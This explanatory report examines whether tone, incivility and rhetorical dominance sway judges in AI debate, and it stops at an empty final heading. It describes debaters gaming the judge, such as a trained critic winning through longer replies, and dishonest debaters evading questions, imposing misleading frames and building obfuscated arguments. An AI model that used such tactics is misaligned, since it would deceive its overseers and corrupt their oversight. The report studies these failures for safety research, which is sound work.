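# How Tone, Civility and Rhetorical Dominance Sway Judges in AI Debate

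## How AI debate works and what counts as style

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle on their own. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge, who may be a person or a less capable AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Researchers are interested in the method mainly as a source of training signals. If judges usually pick the true answer, then rewarding debaters for winning should push them toward the truth. But a debater might win through its style rather than better evidence, for example by sounding more certain, mocking its opponent or taking charge of the discussion.

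### From question to reward

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. In that version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole debate and picks a winner, guided by an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

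"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Because each reply targets a flaw in the previous statement, the judge can follow a single line of argument without weighing every fact about both places. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

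Experiments have set up debates in different ways. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judge first recorded how likely each answer seemed. Each debater then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. After that, everyone took turns, and the judge gave new probabilities each round and decided when to stop. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, which wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words each per round. In both experiments, researchers assigned the answers, so one debater always had to defend a false one. Under the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and can even choose the same one.

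Researchers convert a judge's verdict to a number so they can use it as a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model at Google DeepMind solve mathematics problems while a critic, played by the same model, challenged the solutions. A weaker judge model voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well.

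That calculation treats a vote won by manner the same as a vote won by evidence. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its training score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. It happened in the DeepMind team's early runs, where the judge favored length, and the critic's replies grew much longer and won on almost every problem. The team then imposed word limits. Habits like this matter outside debates too because, as Irving and colleagues note, a trained system can give its answer without holding a debate.

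### Consultancy and the judge alone

Researchers test what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy and assigned their consultant the correct answer half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge could receive as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Judges in their experiment were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

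A further comparison gives the judge no help at all, only the question and the candidate answers. Khan and colleagues ran all three conditions on the same kind of question:

| Condition | What the judge receives | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | One adviser's case | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | Two opposing cases | 88% | 76% |

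Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline for debate to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that an adviser who must defend a false answer half the time is a poor source of help. Consultancy did not help judges answer questions about scientific and technological discoveries in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Some researchers therefore prefer open consultancy, where the adviser picks the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared open consultancy with a debate in which a critic could agree with the proposed solution, so neither condition forced anyone to argue for something false.

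Consultancy is a useful comparison for studying style because no opponent answers the consultant's bluster. If the same bluster sways judges less in a debate, the opponent is a plausible reason.

### Weaker judges, known answers

Debate is meant for a future in which AI systems know more or reason better than the people overseeing them, so experimenters have to create that gap artificially. Irving and colleagues suggested using a gap in knowledge to stand in for a gap in reasoning, by giving the debaters information that the judge can't see. Michael's and Khan's teams both did this with reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they chose to quote. Fiction keeps the judge from relying on prior knowledge, and in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge started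 out giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

The alternative is to pair strong debaters with a less capable judge model and show everyone the same material. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat the unaided judge when the debaters could read text hidden from the judge, but gave little or no advantage on mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions where nothing was hidden. A judge who can't see the source has to rely on the debaters' account of it, and may also rely on their manner. Results about style from hidden-text experiments may therefore not apply to debates where the judge can check the work.

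Researchers also choose questions whose answers they already know, even though debate is intended for questions nobody can answer. They need an answer key to tell whether a judge was right, not just whether the judge was persuaded. The DeepMind training study used its key only to track accuracy, not to reward the debaters, because a developer who had a key for the real task would not need a judge.

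### Style and content

Content is the evidence and reasoning a debater offers for an answer. Style is how the debater presents them, including tone, certainty, courtesy, length and vocabulary. This report focuses on tone, civility and rhetorical dominance.

Confident tone is wording that expresses certainty, whether or not the evidence warrants it. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably", that expresses uncertainty.

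Incivility is insulting, contemptuous or dismissive language aimed at the opponent. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of content moderation, similarly defines it as a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone and labels it separately from intolerance. A debater's tone does not determine whether the point being made is sound or vile.

Rhetorical dominance means controlling an exchange by assertion, volume, framing or dismissal instead of by better evidence. In *Gender and conversational dominance in Japanese conversation*, Itakura and Tsui (2004) describe a related idea, conversational dominance, as control over territory that the speakers share. One speaker may steer the conversation, for instance by asking the questions, or may limit the other's chances to speak. They count only successful attempts, so a question that the other person brushes aside is not dominance. Written debates with fixed turns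 prevent interruption, but debaters can still steer. They can narrow the question, shift the burden of proof, make more claims than the opponent can answer or declare the matter closed.

Here is an invented argument about whether a ferry left port before a storm warning, written four ways with the same facts.

| Manner | The argument |
|---|---|
| Plain | The harbor log puts the departure at 6:10, and the coast guard issued the warning at 6:40. The harbormaster sometimes wrote entries from memory, so the ferry probably left first. |
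| Confident tone | The harbor log puts the departure at 6:10, and the coast guard issued the warning at 6:40. The harbormaster sometimes wrote entries from memory, but the ferry left first, beyond any doubt. |
| Incivility | The harbor log puts the departure at 6:10, and the coast guard issued the warning at 6:40. The harbormaster sometimes wrote entries from memory, so the ferry probably left first. My opponent either can't read a clock or hopes that you can't. |
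| Rhetorical dominance | Only the harbor log matters here. It puts the departure at 6:10, and the coast guard issued the warning at 6:40. Yes, the harbormaster sometimes wrote entries from memory. Unless my opponent can produce a second log, we are done: the ferry probably left first. |

Real debaters mix these styles freely, and a sneer can be both an insult and a way of closing off a topic. The confident version has a deeper problem, because swapping "probably" for "beyond any doubt" changes the claim as well as the tone. A speaker's confidence can convey information about the evidence, so a judge who considers it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

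Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, studied pairs of people who had to identify a target together, such as a suspect among nine photographs. One partner had a good likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's. The better-informed partners tended to be more confident, and their confidence persuaded their partners. Since both earned money by agreeing on the right face, deferring to the more confident one made sense. The researchers limit the finding to people with common interests, though. A used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years is unlikely to persuade a buyer this way, because the buyer knows the dealer wants a sale. Debaters are in the dealer's position because they are rewarded for winning.

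AI models have also been poorly calibrated, meaning that how sure they sound has not matched how often they are right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) had ten models hold 60 policy debates and privately rate their chances of winning after each round. Their average confidence rose from 72.9% at the start to 83% by the final round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%, even though only one side could win. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test. Those models got fewer than a third of the questions right, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

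Removing every expression of certainty would still discard useful information. Some arguments combine several weak pieces of evidence. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Unlike a confident tone, a stated confidence level gives the judge a claim to check.

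### Testing style on both sides

Suppose an experimenter rewrites only the incorrect side's arguments in a confident tone, and judges make more mistakes. The tone may have made that side more persuasive, or it may have distracted the judges, in which case they would have done worse whichever side used it. The experimenter can test this by giving the same tone to the correct side in other debates. If the tone is persuasive, accuracy should rise when the correct side uses it and fall when the incorrect side does. If it is merely distracting, accuracy should fall in both cases. If it makes a debater less credible, accuracy should fall when the correct side uses it and rise when the incorrect side does.

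Counting how often confident debaters win can't isolate the effect of tone, because debaters with the truth on their side may sound surer as a result of having better evidence. Khan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they measured how persuasive each model was. They had the two debaters swap answers and averaged the results, so that neither benefited from drawing the easier side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) applied this two-sided design to style in an experiment at Brown University, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

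Speaking order also needs to be controlled for. An order effect is a change in the verdict caused only by who speaks first or last. If the confident debater always spoke first, nobody could separate the effect of confidence from the effect of order. Khan's team had its model judges read each debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time.

An invented example shows why researchers need the two sides' results separately. Say a judge is right 75% of the time when both debaters write plainly, and a certain style moves verdicts 9 percentage points toward whoever uses it. When only the right side uses the style, the judge is right 84% of the time. When only the wrong side does, the figure is 66%. If *w* is the share of debates in which the wrong side is the user, then

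accuracy = 75 + 9 × (1 − 2*w*).

If only one side uses the style in each debate, and the right and wrong sides use it equally often, *w* is 0.5 and accuracy is 75%, the mean of 84% and 66%. An experimenter who looked only at that average would conclude that the style has no effect. If the wrong side is the one using the style in 80% of debates, accuracy falls to 69.6%.

Against a plain opponent, adopting the style raises a debater's win rate by 9 percentage points whichever side it argues, from 75% to 84% on the right side and from 25% to 34% on the wrong side. Training on verdicts would therefore reward the style, and this reward can go unnoticed when the judge's accuracy stays the same.

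The style may not help both sides equally. If it were worth 12 points to a debater who was right and only 6 to one who was wrong, perhaps because an opponent can expose false confidence more easily, then accuracy would rise to 78% when both debaters used it equally.

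## The argument that debate rewards rhetoric over truth

The pessimistic case against debate doesn't depend on careless or gullible judges. A sensible person who can't settle a question will look for other clues about whom to believe, and a speaker's manner is an obvious one. If developers then reward whatever persuades that person, they may end up with debaters that are good at seeming right. The argument has four premises:

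1. Judges fall back on shortcuts, such as how sure a speaker sounds, when they can't check a claim.
2. Developers want debate for questions that judges can't check.
3. Style is cheap to produce and slow to rebut.
4. Training finds whatever wins.

The second premise only restates Irving and colleagues' purpose in proposing debate. The first and third are empirical, so experiments could disprove either one. The fourth is partly true by definition, since training rewards whatever wins, but whether debaters in a real training run would discover a particular trick is also an empirical question.

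Much of this argument comes from people who want debate to succeed. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) concluded that nobody knew whether people are good enough judges for the method to work. They imagined a judge with a strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. Such a judge might accept misleading evidence and then resist any explanation of why it was wrong. The best strategy for winning that judge over could be "quite malicious".

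### What people do when they can't check

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that checking an AI system's answers made people trust those answers more. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-option questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. About half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

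GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants who had the research questions ended with 73% accuracy and the others with 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and again after their research, even when it was wrong. The research helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

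Participants' notes help explain why it rose at all. Many treated finding no evidence against the answer as a reason to believe it. One found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and decided that the AI must be correct. But 20 minutes of searching in an unfamiliar field will often produce no evidence for or against an answer. When GPT-4 answered incorrectly, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

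Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The researchers suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, a strategy that works less well when only the model can answer the question.

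Debate might not fail in the same way, because an opponent is supposed to supply the contrary evidence that the freelancers failed to find. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds, but in an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, they showed some participants one argument for each answer. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

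Debate is most clearly at risk when the judge knows, or can guess, which answer the AI system favors, because the judge may lean toward the system before hearing any arguments. A weak rebuttal could then make the judge more confident in the favored answer, as a fruitless search for counterevidence would, because nothing has disproved it.

This only partially supports the first premise. The freelancers did use a shortcut, GPT-4's track record, but nobody varied how confident its answers sounded. Irving and Askell thought people might judge calm, factual debates better than emotional ones, but allowed that the opposite could be true.

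### How to avoid being pinned down

Supporters of debate answer the second premise by arguing that even if a judge cannot check the whole question, the debaters can narrow their disagreement until it is about something the judge can check. Irving and Askell describe a game built on this idea. Two people look at a photo of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw while arguing and the single pixel each player may reveal at the end. In informal play, the honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. Irving and Askell were wary of reading much into this, partly because people struggle to lie quickly and fluently, and AI systems may not.

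Narrowing also works only if the dishonest debater can't evade it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on the second stage of a project that tested debate with human debaters. In the first stage, at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, the team tried several kinds of question and settled on short, confusing physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. When debaters could write whatever they liked, the debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

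The dishonest debaters often evaded awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or complaining that they were too vague to answer. They then asked questions of their own to regain control of the discussion. Some set up a misleading way of breaking down the problem and filled it in with individually true statements. An honest debater who had to spend time attacking that framework did worse than one who got to build a case first. Judges also found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

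These are forms of rhetorical dominance, and they make the third premise plausible. In the invented ferry dispute, "Only the harbor log matters here" takes six words. An opponent who thinks the radio records matter too must explain what those records contain, why the log could be wrong and how the two fit together, all within a word limit.

Evasion also helps the debater with the weaker case more. Either debater can adopt a confident tone, but one with a sound case has much less reason to dodge a question. The pessimistic argument depends on this kind of imbalance, because judges could still decide on the evidence if a style helped both sides equally.

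The OpenAI team changed the rules in response. Debaters had to state their answers and supporting claims at the same time, so that neither could impose a framework by going first. They then objected to each other's claims, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. The rounds continued until the judge had only a narrow point to decide.

Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. For example, a debater could argue that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), by claiming that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each claim is true if "between" includes both ends, but the total counts 5 twice. The team therefore added a form of cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent and quote its answers to the judge. The copy answers before it is clear which meaning will be convenient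 later, so a debater who shifts between meanings risks a visible contradiction. With human debaters, a teammate could act as the copy.

Under the new rules, a dishonest debater could still avoid refutation by making an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the flaw was. The honest debater then had nothing specific to attack. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

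The team was looking for failures it could fix quickly and had given up on large statistical comparisons, so its debates show that these tactics can work but not how often they do. It also held debate to a high standard, wanting judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

A judge can also go wrong simply by misunderstanding the question. This led a layperson to side with the liar in an informal debate about theoretical computer science that Irving and Askell ran. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In their next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw.

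### What training adds

A person who discovers that dodging works may do it occasionally, but training could make it a habit for an AI debater. If debaters are trained only to win, the judge's verdicts are their only reason to be truthful. Irving and Askell therefore expect debaters to learn either to help whichever judge developers choose or to exploit that judge's weaknesses. The critic that won by writing longer replies in the DeepMind runs is a small example of such exploitation.

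*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that training pressure on AI systems that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If a developer sees fewer errors, it may be only because the obvious ones have become rarer.

If researchers recruit debaters at random and the honest ones win, the result is encouraging but calls for caution, because more practiced debaters might still learn to lie successfully. Irving and Askell want experiments to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest, which requires debaters who have had every chance to find a better strategy.

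Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Judges who can follow a good rebuttal and give up a mistaken belief will reach better answers than they could alone, while judges who can't will do worse. If so, debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. Irving and Askell call this an intuition and warn that the threshold could differ widely from one question to the next.

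*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports results that loosely fit the idea. People who judged debates about science and technology went from 41.3% correct beforehand to 57.6% afterward. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable judge, also fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved. These results don't test the fourth premise, because the researchers used an existing model as the debater and didn't train it to persuade these judges.

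### Why more votes don't remove a shared error

The main reply to the pessimistic argument is that judges' random errors should cancel over enough verdicts, since one judge may fall for a confident tone that another finds off-putting. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, makes this precise. If 101 judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But as Irving and Askell note, the theorem also works in reverse. If each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

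Extra votes help when judges err in different directions and hurt when most of them err in the same direction. Asking one judge repeatedly, as the DeepMind team did, has a similar limit, because a model that favors long replies will tend to favor them in all eight of its votes.

There is good reason to expect people to share errors as well. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error in human judgments. Arguments can also share errors, for instance when five of them rest on the same bad assumption. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a forum version of the paper on AI safety research, argues that one reason debate may not work is that there is no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

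Shared errors could be rare and still decide most debates. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) explains why, using a theoretical model of debate in which a hard question branches into a huge tree of smaller ones and a human judge answers the simplest questions at the ends of the branches. Debate saves time by skipping most of the tree. The judge's error rate depends on which questions one counts. A judge might be wrong on 1% of the questions that people normally face, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that mostly fall within that 1%. If the judge's blind spots came up 50 times as often in debates as in ordinary life, the 1% error rate would become 50%.

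In a hypothetical case, an honest argument has 1,000 steps and the judge assesses 990 of them correctly. If the ten errors are random, the honest debater can ask the judge to look again at any disputed step, and the judge will usually get it right. If the judge gets the same ten steps wrong every time, a dishonest opponent who knows about them needs to dispute only one, because asking the judge again produces the same wrong answer.

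Debate could fail even if debaters never learn to exploit the judge. In a forum comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation that could, in principle, explore every branch. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may already be unsafe, and a debate that reproduced its result perfectly would not make it safe.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines debates that break a question into smaller parts. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris et al. show that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win. They argue that high average accuracy is not enough, because judges must also be reliable on any claim a dishonest debater could steer them to. They suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

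They also predict that a bias shared by the judges will survive a majority vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a test of this with panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. The researchers gave some copies true background beliefs and others false ones, so that half the panels had a misinformed majority. Three-judge panels voted for the right answer 53.8% of the time and seven-judge panels 56.3%, which was not a significant improvement. We would expect a result near 50% if most panels kept their majority's belief. But because the researchers planted the false beliefs, the experiment doesn't show whether real judges share a weakness for a confident tone.

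Irving proposes a partial fix in which one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on any set of up to a fraction ε of the questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would succeed even if the judge erred on the questions where errors would damage it most.

A reader objected that this might be too strict, because all the questions that bear on a particular case could make up less than ε of the total, and Bob could then overwrite every one of them. The same discussion also covered the difficulty of measuring ε without an answer key. One person suggested in reply that larger, more expert teams could sometimes get more accurate answers by taking longer, and researchers could compare the judge's answers with those.

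## The argument that an opposing debater exposes empty rhetoric

The optimistic view of debate accepts that a judge who can't check a claim may be swayed by how a debater words it, but holds that the opponent can check it. The opponent has the same information as the speaker, reads every statement and gains by pointing out any weakness. If a confident claim has no support, the opponent should be able to show that and win.

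### Why a bluff should lose

Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They call this claim empirical, so it could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

If it does hold, there is a further argument about where training should lead. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If one debater lies and the other can expose the lie, the liar loses and would do better to tell the truth. If both tell the truth, a debater that switches to lying gives its opponent an easy rebuttal, so neither has a reason to switch. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training will get close to one. Since debaters choose their own answers in this version, neither has to defend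 a falsehood. Being convincing should then mean finding points the other side missed "rather than misleading salesmanship".

A counting problem illustrates the idea. Alice says how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers. Bob thinks she is wrong, but the judge can't count that far. Alice must now say how many fall in the lower half of the range, which also commits her to a figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these figures must be false too, and Bob says which one. They split that half again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality however certain Alice sounds.

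Irving and colleagues prove that debates of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect play, and its judge is an algorithm that doesn't respond to tone, so the proof can't show that a person would resist a confident speaker.

It also gives the debaters unlimited computing power, although a rebuttal is only a threat if the opponent has enough computing power to find it. In the original framework, the number of steps the honest debater needs might grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even when the dishonest debater can use exponentially many.

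Tone played no part in the first experiment either, because the debaters used no words. Two programs disagreed about which digit a handwritten image showed, and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. In those debates, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When this rule was dropped and any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time, so evasion still helped the liar.

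*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. One of the four main claims, that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest, is still an assumption.

### What the argument predicts about tone

The original claim is about lies, so applying it to style requires an extra inference. In the invented ferry dispute, the confident debater said that the ferry left first "beyond any doubt". "Beyond any doubt" is a false claim about the evidence, because the harbormaster sometimes wrote log entries from memory. The opponent can point this out, but would have had nothing to attack if the debater had written "probably".

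Whether such a bluff pays depends on how often the opponent exposes it and how much the judge then holds it against the debater. Say that bluffing raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if it goes unchallenged and lowers it by 30 if the opponent exposes it. These numbers are invented. If *r* is the chance of exposure, then

average gain = 10 × (1 − *r*) − 30 × *r* = 10 − 40*r*.

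The bluff helps a debater only if the opponent exposes it less than 25% of the time. A debater with solid evidence can use the same tone at little risk and keep nearly all of the 10 points, because there is no bluff to expose. The argument therefore implies that confidence will stop helping debaters when the evidence doesn't warrant it, not that judges will ignore confidence.

When an opponent exposes a debater, the judge has to impose the penalty. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to penalize any statement that the opponent shows to be misleading. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to penalize lies heavily, but their judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This habit could hurt the honest side, as when a dishonest debater convinced a judge that the honest one had lied.

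To expose empty rhetoric, a debater needs ability similar to the opponent's, since a much stronger debater may tell lies that a weaker one can't refute. Irving and colleagues propose having one model play both sides. The debater also needs a chance to reply, which nobody has after the last statement in a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, paired four models in every combination and had them speak in turn. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The second speaker had an extra rebuttal as well as the last word, so the result doesn't show that unanswered bluffs were the cause.

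A debater who expects to lose has less reason to fear exposure. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a player who is behind may start a risky fight because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. Misleading the judge could be a similar gamble, and it would appeal most to the debater with the weaker case. They suggest that judges could award graded scores instead of a simple win or loss, which would discourage gambles that lower a debater's average score.

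The argument is weakest for insults and framing. The insult "My opponent either can't read a clock or hopes that you can't" contains almost no information about the ferry, so refuting it uses up words without helping the judge determine the departure time. Irving and colleagues foresee a related problem with emotional arguments. Under their rules, a debater can win by exposing a single flaw. But if the opponent has made one moving point and one weaker point, the judge may still believe the moving one after the weaker one is refuted.

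### How much debate improves accuracy

If opponents expose bad arguments, judges should be right more often when they hear two debaters than when they hear one adviser. In most experiments with human judges, they were. The early experiments used fiction, on which judges had no opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which judges had strong opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers scientific and technological developments that few people know about.

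| Study | Debaters | Judges | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | People | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 48.75% | 57.6% |
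| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.6% | 78.9% |

Debate led by about 9 or 10 points in four of the five comparisons with human judges. The exception was the 2023 comparison using GPT-4, which was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did and often repeated quotes. A debater also has to be able to write a rebuttal to expose a bluff, and on a five-point scale, judges gave GPT-4 1.6 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, against 2.5 for people. GPT-4 was also a poor liar. Judges went wrong 40% of the time when a human consultant defended the false answer, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did.

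Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength. For the strongest debaters, one model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge, without seeing the story or being told which answer was right. The more persuasive a debater was, the bigger its advantage when defending the right answer rather than the wrong one. When a debater faced a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if that debater was more persuasive.

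Selecting consultants for persuasiveness had the opposite effect. It helped them more when they were defending wrong answers, and judges' accuracy fell. This contrast is the best evidence for the optimistic view, since the same selection pressure improved accuracy only when an opponent was present.

The selection may not have favored style, though. Word limits kept debaters from winning by writing more, and the stronger debaters used more quotes that software had confirmed were in the story. Of the human judges who gave feedback, 81% said they relied mainly on quotes. Debaters in this experiment may have persuaded judges largely by finding good evidence.

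The gains were smaller when Kenton and colleagues (2024) went beyond tasks that hide a text from the judge. They tested four judge models of varying ability on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters. Debate beat consultancy in every kind of task. But on text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with a debate than on its own. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

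The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to make debaters more successful without making judges significantly more accurate. The chosen arguments may have helped right and wrong debaters about equally, as a purely stylistic advantage would. Or the selection may have had too small an effect to measure.

Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the model defended the answer it would have given by itself. With an opponent arguing the other side, judges were much more likely to reject that answer when it was wrong, but also somewhat more likely to reject it when it was right. An opponent seems to make judges more skeptical of a speaker, whether or not the speaker is right.

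Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half of whom were skeptical of them. The participants judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. In each, they gave an initial verdict on a claim, questioned the AI systems over three rounds and then gave a final verdict. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

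A lone consultant could be very persuasive, whether arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 74.7% changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one. Only 49.3% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued against it. Debate offered some protection against being talked out of a correct answer. Judges with mainstream views abandoned one in 8.6% of their debates, compared with 22.9% of their consultancies.

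Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For skeptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate was also no better than consultancy at correcting judges who were confidently wrong. Among judges who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, about a third corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, but this difference could also be due to chance.

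The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reports a smaller success than its headline figures suggest. Each participant judged a single exchange on a topic such as supersonic aircraft, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, but the consultancy group started at 51.25%, so it had less room to improve. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges. With a group that size, the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the judges may have ended up little better than chance.

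Most model judges already knew the answers, and of the five commercial models tested without planted beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.85% to 90.4%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates, even though these included the correct case, while consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges facts they lack and least when it has to overturn their existing beliefs. The researchers may also have confused the model by telling it both to argue from the false belief and to revise that belief for good reasons.

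### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

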